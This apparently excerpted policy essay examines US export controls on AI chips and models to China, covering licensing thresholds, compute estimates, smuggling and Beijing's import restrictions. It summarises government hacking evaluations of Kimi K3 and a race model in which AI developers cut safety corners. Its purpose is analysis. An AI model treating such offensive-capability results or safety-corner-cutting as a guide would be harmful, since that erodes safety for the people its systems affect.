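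To sell its H200 chips to a Chinese company such as Alibaba, Nvidia needs an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires Nvidia to certify that the chip scores below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia must also show that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its American shipments. An independent American laboratory tests samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Officials then decide whether to grant the license.

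Few chips had reached China this way by the summer, when the main obstacle was the Chinese government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

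The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. That is about as much as 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, can provide. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there may pass chips on. As with satellites under ITAR, an American chip remains subject to export controls even inside a foreign-made product.

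### How much computing power China has

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI compares Huawei's likely output in 2026 with Nvidia's.

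| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113 million | 224 million |

By this estimate, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its most immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC on manufacturing processes that are several years old until at least 2030.

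These are comparisons on paper, and other measures are more favorable to Huawei. Tom's Hardware places its newest chip between the H100 and H200 in performance, while Epoch AI puts it at about half the H100's speed at a common level of precision. Huawei also links up to 384 chips into one system, which makes up for some of the chips' weakness but uses a great deal of power. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in practice may be wider than the figures suggest.

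The controls probably caused a much larger share of this lag than CoCom did of the Soviet lag. Soviet factories often failed even when they had Western equipment. Huawei, by contrast, is short of specific items that the controls cover, and its output rises when it gets them. Its leading chip in 2025 used processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A rough comparison also suggests that the controls greatly reduced China's purchases. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China alone had kept buying close to that share, it would now have about twice its present share of the world's AI computing power.

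Smuggling has offset part of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. One sign of the trade is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Yet the median estimate implies that all the AI chips China had by the end of 2025, smuggled or not, amounted to roughly a tenth of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

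### The smaller gap in models

China trails by much less in AI models than in chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the leading American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times.

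The gap was wider on a harder test, in which the testers asked the models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for an ordinary user. It may also differ for other skills. Still, a country with about a seventh of America's computing power has produced a model that can sometimes break into a weakly defended network by itself.

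One explanation is that training a good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. Those chips provided around a thousandth of the computing power China had a year later. Newer models need far more computing power, but a government or a large company can still concentrate scarce chips on one project, just as the Soviet Union gave its military first claim on good equipment.

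Both sides of the debate cite DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies have since published, and that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3 partly shows what a loophole allowed. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money, so he presumably thought it could have done more with more of them.

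The controls probably limit how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is. Each copy of a model needs chips to run, and so does each experiment to improve it. China's shortage of chips gives the United States only a modest advantage if AI matters mainly through one powerful model, but a much larger advantage if millions of copies do research or military work at once.

### China's own restrictions

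The Chinese government now limits imports of the chips that Washington agreed to sell. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce all year. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. In mainland China, sellers were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

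Beijing evidently thinks the shortage is worth bearing to protect demand for Chinese chips. Officials have told companies to prefer those chips for running models and to use H200s for training. The H200 sales therefore give Washington less leverage than a supplier would normally expect, because Beijing is already preparing to do without them. China seems determined not to repeat the mistake India made when it shelved its own design for a cryogenic engine because the Soviet Union offered a better one.

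China can also withhold things that the United States needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after the new American rules on chipmaking tools. In October 2025 it claimed control over foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, much as Washington controls foreign products containing American technology.

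That dispute ended in a truce. The United States had just extended its restrictions to companies owned by listed Chinese firms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that extension. China also suspended its October measures for a year. The Soviet Union had few exports that CoCom's members could not replace, so it could not retaliate in this way. Chip controls therefore risk a counter-embargo as well as lost sales, and Beijing has already used the threat of one to get an American rule suspended.

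### Guarding chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should guard advanced chips much as they guard enriched uranium. Governments would track the chips and stop smuggling, partly with chips that can confirm their own location. The proposal is meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and the paper argues that China has reason to support it.

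The comparison with nuclear technology holds in some respects, but it fits chipmaking tools better than chips and hardly fits trained models at all.

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Chipmaking tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it | States with enrichment plants | A few designers, who depend heavily on TSMC | One company for the most advanced lithography machines | A few companies for the best, anyone for open-weight models |
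| How long it stays useful | Practically forever | Several years | Many years, with servicing | Often months at the frontier |
| Whether others can use it from a distance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How hard it is to copy | Hard | Hard | Very hard | Very easy |

The IAEA can work with a fixed quantity because 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic bomb. Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous AI system needs, and the number falls as programmers find more efficient methods. The IAEA had to track only 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, whereas Nvidia will ship nearly six million chips this year, mostly to ordinary businesses. Inspectors could not visit each one, so Hendrycks and his co-authors want chips that report their location.

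Unlike uranium, chips wear out and become outdated. A target that has smuggled in a stock of chips must keep smuggling to stay close to the frontier, so a control that starts late can still have an effect. But older chips stay useful for longer than this suggests. The price of the H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100, tripled in China over the past year.

Denying tools has the longest effect, because a chip factory produces for years and only one company sells lithography machines of this kind. Kemp reached a similar view about controls on high-performance centrifuges. Tools also need spare parts and engineers. Lind and Mastanduno report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that American officials pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies' staff from maintaining machines already in China. Cutting off this support would have a more immediate effect than refusing to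 supply machines in the first place, and would give more cause for resentment.

### Absorption and short delays

Lind and Mastanduno argue that chip controls will do worse than CoCom because China can absorb, spread and improve on foreign technology, which the Soviet Union often could not do. They point to Huawei, which has designed new chips and written its own operating system since American sanctions badly damaged it in 2019 and 2020. China also trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did, so those allies lose more by joining an embargo.

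They are surely right about absorption, but a target's skill at using technology has two opposite effects. A capable target replaces what it is denied sooner and makes good use of whatever leaks, but it would also have made good use of what it never received. Withholding a memory factory from the Soviet Union did little harm if the factory would have run at 5% of capacity. A Chinese company would have put every H100 to work, so each chip withheld from it makes more difference. China's skill is therefore a reason to expect both that the controls have had a larger effect so far and that they will weaken over time.

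The speed of AI progress strengthens the case for even a brief delay. A six-month lag in submarine design hardly mattered in a rivalry that lasted four decades, but a six-month lag in AI could matter a great deal if the decisive period lasts only two years. In the invented example at the start, possessing the technology added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, so each year of delay reduced the summed risk by 0.4 points. If advanced AI added 4 points a year, a six-month delay would reduce the summed risk by 2 points.

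The benefit lasts if, by the end of those six months, the leader has made its systems safer or reached an agreement. If it has only built more powerful systems, the dangerous period has moved but is no less dangerous.

### Whether a threshold can hold

US export thresholds for supercomputers did not hold in the 1990s, because buyers could link cheap processors together and the computing power already available to target countries kept rising. AI chips look easier to control for now. China's own chips are improving slowly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by next year, up from about seven times. But buyers can still link weaker chips together, so a limit on the power of each chip does not stop a buyer who can afford enough of them. The three largest Chinese internet companies have reportedly ordered more than three million Nvidia graphics cards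 that are weak enough to export legally, with a total list price above $35 billion.

American officials have responded by also limiting quantity. The January 2026 rule caps total shipments of a chip, and the November rule counts the computing power that a data center provides to Chinese customers. Limits on quantity fit the technology better than per-chip limits but are harder to enforce. Because a company could divide its work among several data centers, the November rule adds together the computing power of linked centers. To enforce it, officials would have to know how the centers share work and who ultimately owns each customer.

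Export controls on a model are useless if anyone can already download one as good. Refusing to export an American model no better than Kimi K3, for example, would be as futile as the old limits on encryption. The July tests suggest that some American models were much better than Kimi K3, so there was still something to withhold. But Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, and each such release makes controls useless for more models.

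### What outsiders can see

The high estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low one, which shows how much the controls have hidden. If American companies had sold those chips openly, Washington would know how many China had and who had bought them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers must identify their customers.

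Rented chips are easier to monitor than smuggled ones. When a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data center, the operator can see how much computing power the company uses and can cut off its access. This arrangement is closer to Washington's past exports of supercomputers under round-the-clock surveillance than to a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents renting as a way around controls on shipments. That is also a fair description, because the customer can take the finished model home and the operator cannot easily tell what the model is for.

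The November rule's effect on visibility depends on how officials use it. Data centers already serving large Chinese customers must obtain a license within 90 days to keep doing so, and Washington should learn a good deal from the applications about who is renting what. If officials grant many of them with conditions, they will gain information and leverage. If they refuse nearly all, customers will have more reason to smuggle chips or to move their work to Huawei chips inside China, where Americans cannot check what is being done.

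### When a larger lead allows more caution

The strongest safety argument for denial is that a country far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this logic as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

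In a model with two teams that know each other's capability, Δ is the leader's advantage. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind which of them wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore cuts corners if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must keep *s* no higher than Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

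| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the chance of disaster by a third, but the benefit disappears if the measures that increase the lead also raise enmity by half. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much the chip controls have increased Chinese hostility, which has many other causes. But because the chance of disaster in the model depends on enmity as well as the lead, the size of the lead cannot settle the question alone.

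Its other results give mixed support for denial. Adding teams can increase the danger, so a regime that keeps some countries out of the race may help, while one that leads them to build their own systems may do harm. More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, whereas inspections calmed fears in most of the nuclear record. The results differ because the teams in the model can only race, and cannot sign an agreement and use what they see to check it.

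Real followers can also steal the leader's work or attack it, which the model leaves out. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, first by hacking and if necessary by striking data centers, and suggests that this threat might deter states from seeking such an advantage. The Iranian case is discouraging, because the sabotage of 2020 and 2021 delayed enrichment by months and Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60% and reducing inspectors' access.

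The leader also has to use its advantage to improve safety, and an American lead over China does not ensure this. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes American companies as locked in an enduring contest with each other because none has a secure advantage. When a company decides how long to test a model, the lead that matters is the one over its nearest competitor, which may be a few weeks. Chip controls on China do not lengthen that lead. The government would have to require caution from all the leading companies at once, which a lead over China would make easier.

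Caution that lasts more than a few months probably also needs China's agreement. After 1974, suppliers offered reactors to countries that accepted inspections, and Washington could similarly offer China chips in return for limits on their use. A large American advantage makes that offer more valuable. But each year of denial gives Beijing more reason to build a separate supply chain, and once it has one, it will need American chips less. A separate supply chain would also leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

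### The order of June 2026 and the allies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. It apparently did so because the models were good at hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Lawfare (2026) dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

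Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Like the McMahon Act of 1946, the measure applied to allies as well as rivals. It also affected American customers on a larger scale than any earlier case in this history. A machine tool under export controls stays available at home, but a company that serves all its users through one online system may have to cut off everyone to cut off foreigners.

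Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order showed that Washington could withdraw advanced AI from its allies within days, a risk that had been only theoretical. Allies increasingly need this AI to find flaws in their own networks before attackers do. Few countries can respond by building their own systems, because the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. The cost of training a leading model also grows two to three and a half times each year.

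They therefore recommend a mix of cheaper protections. Allies could negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources regionally, and run models on computers they control. Most of these measures would still leave allies relying on American chips, as India did when it built its own supercomputers. The measures would protect them against a sudden order to withdraw a model, but not against a long embargo on hardware.

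The satellite controls suggest that such hedging can outlast the rule that caused it, since some European firms redesigned their satellites to avoid American parts. But three weeks without two models is a much smaller shock than years of licensing delays, and allies will probably keep using American models while those are clearly better. A repeat would do more damage than the first order did. Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models, so an ally that wants a model no government can switch off may well choose one from China, the country the controls were meant to hold back. The November 2026 rule removed a general control on exporting model weights, in place since January 2025, but it gave allies no assurance against another order like the one in June.
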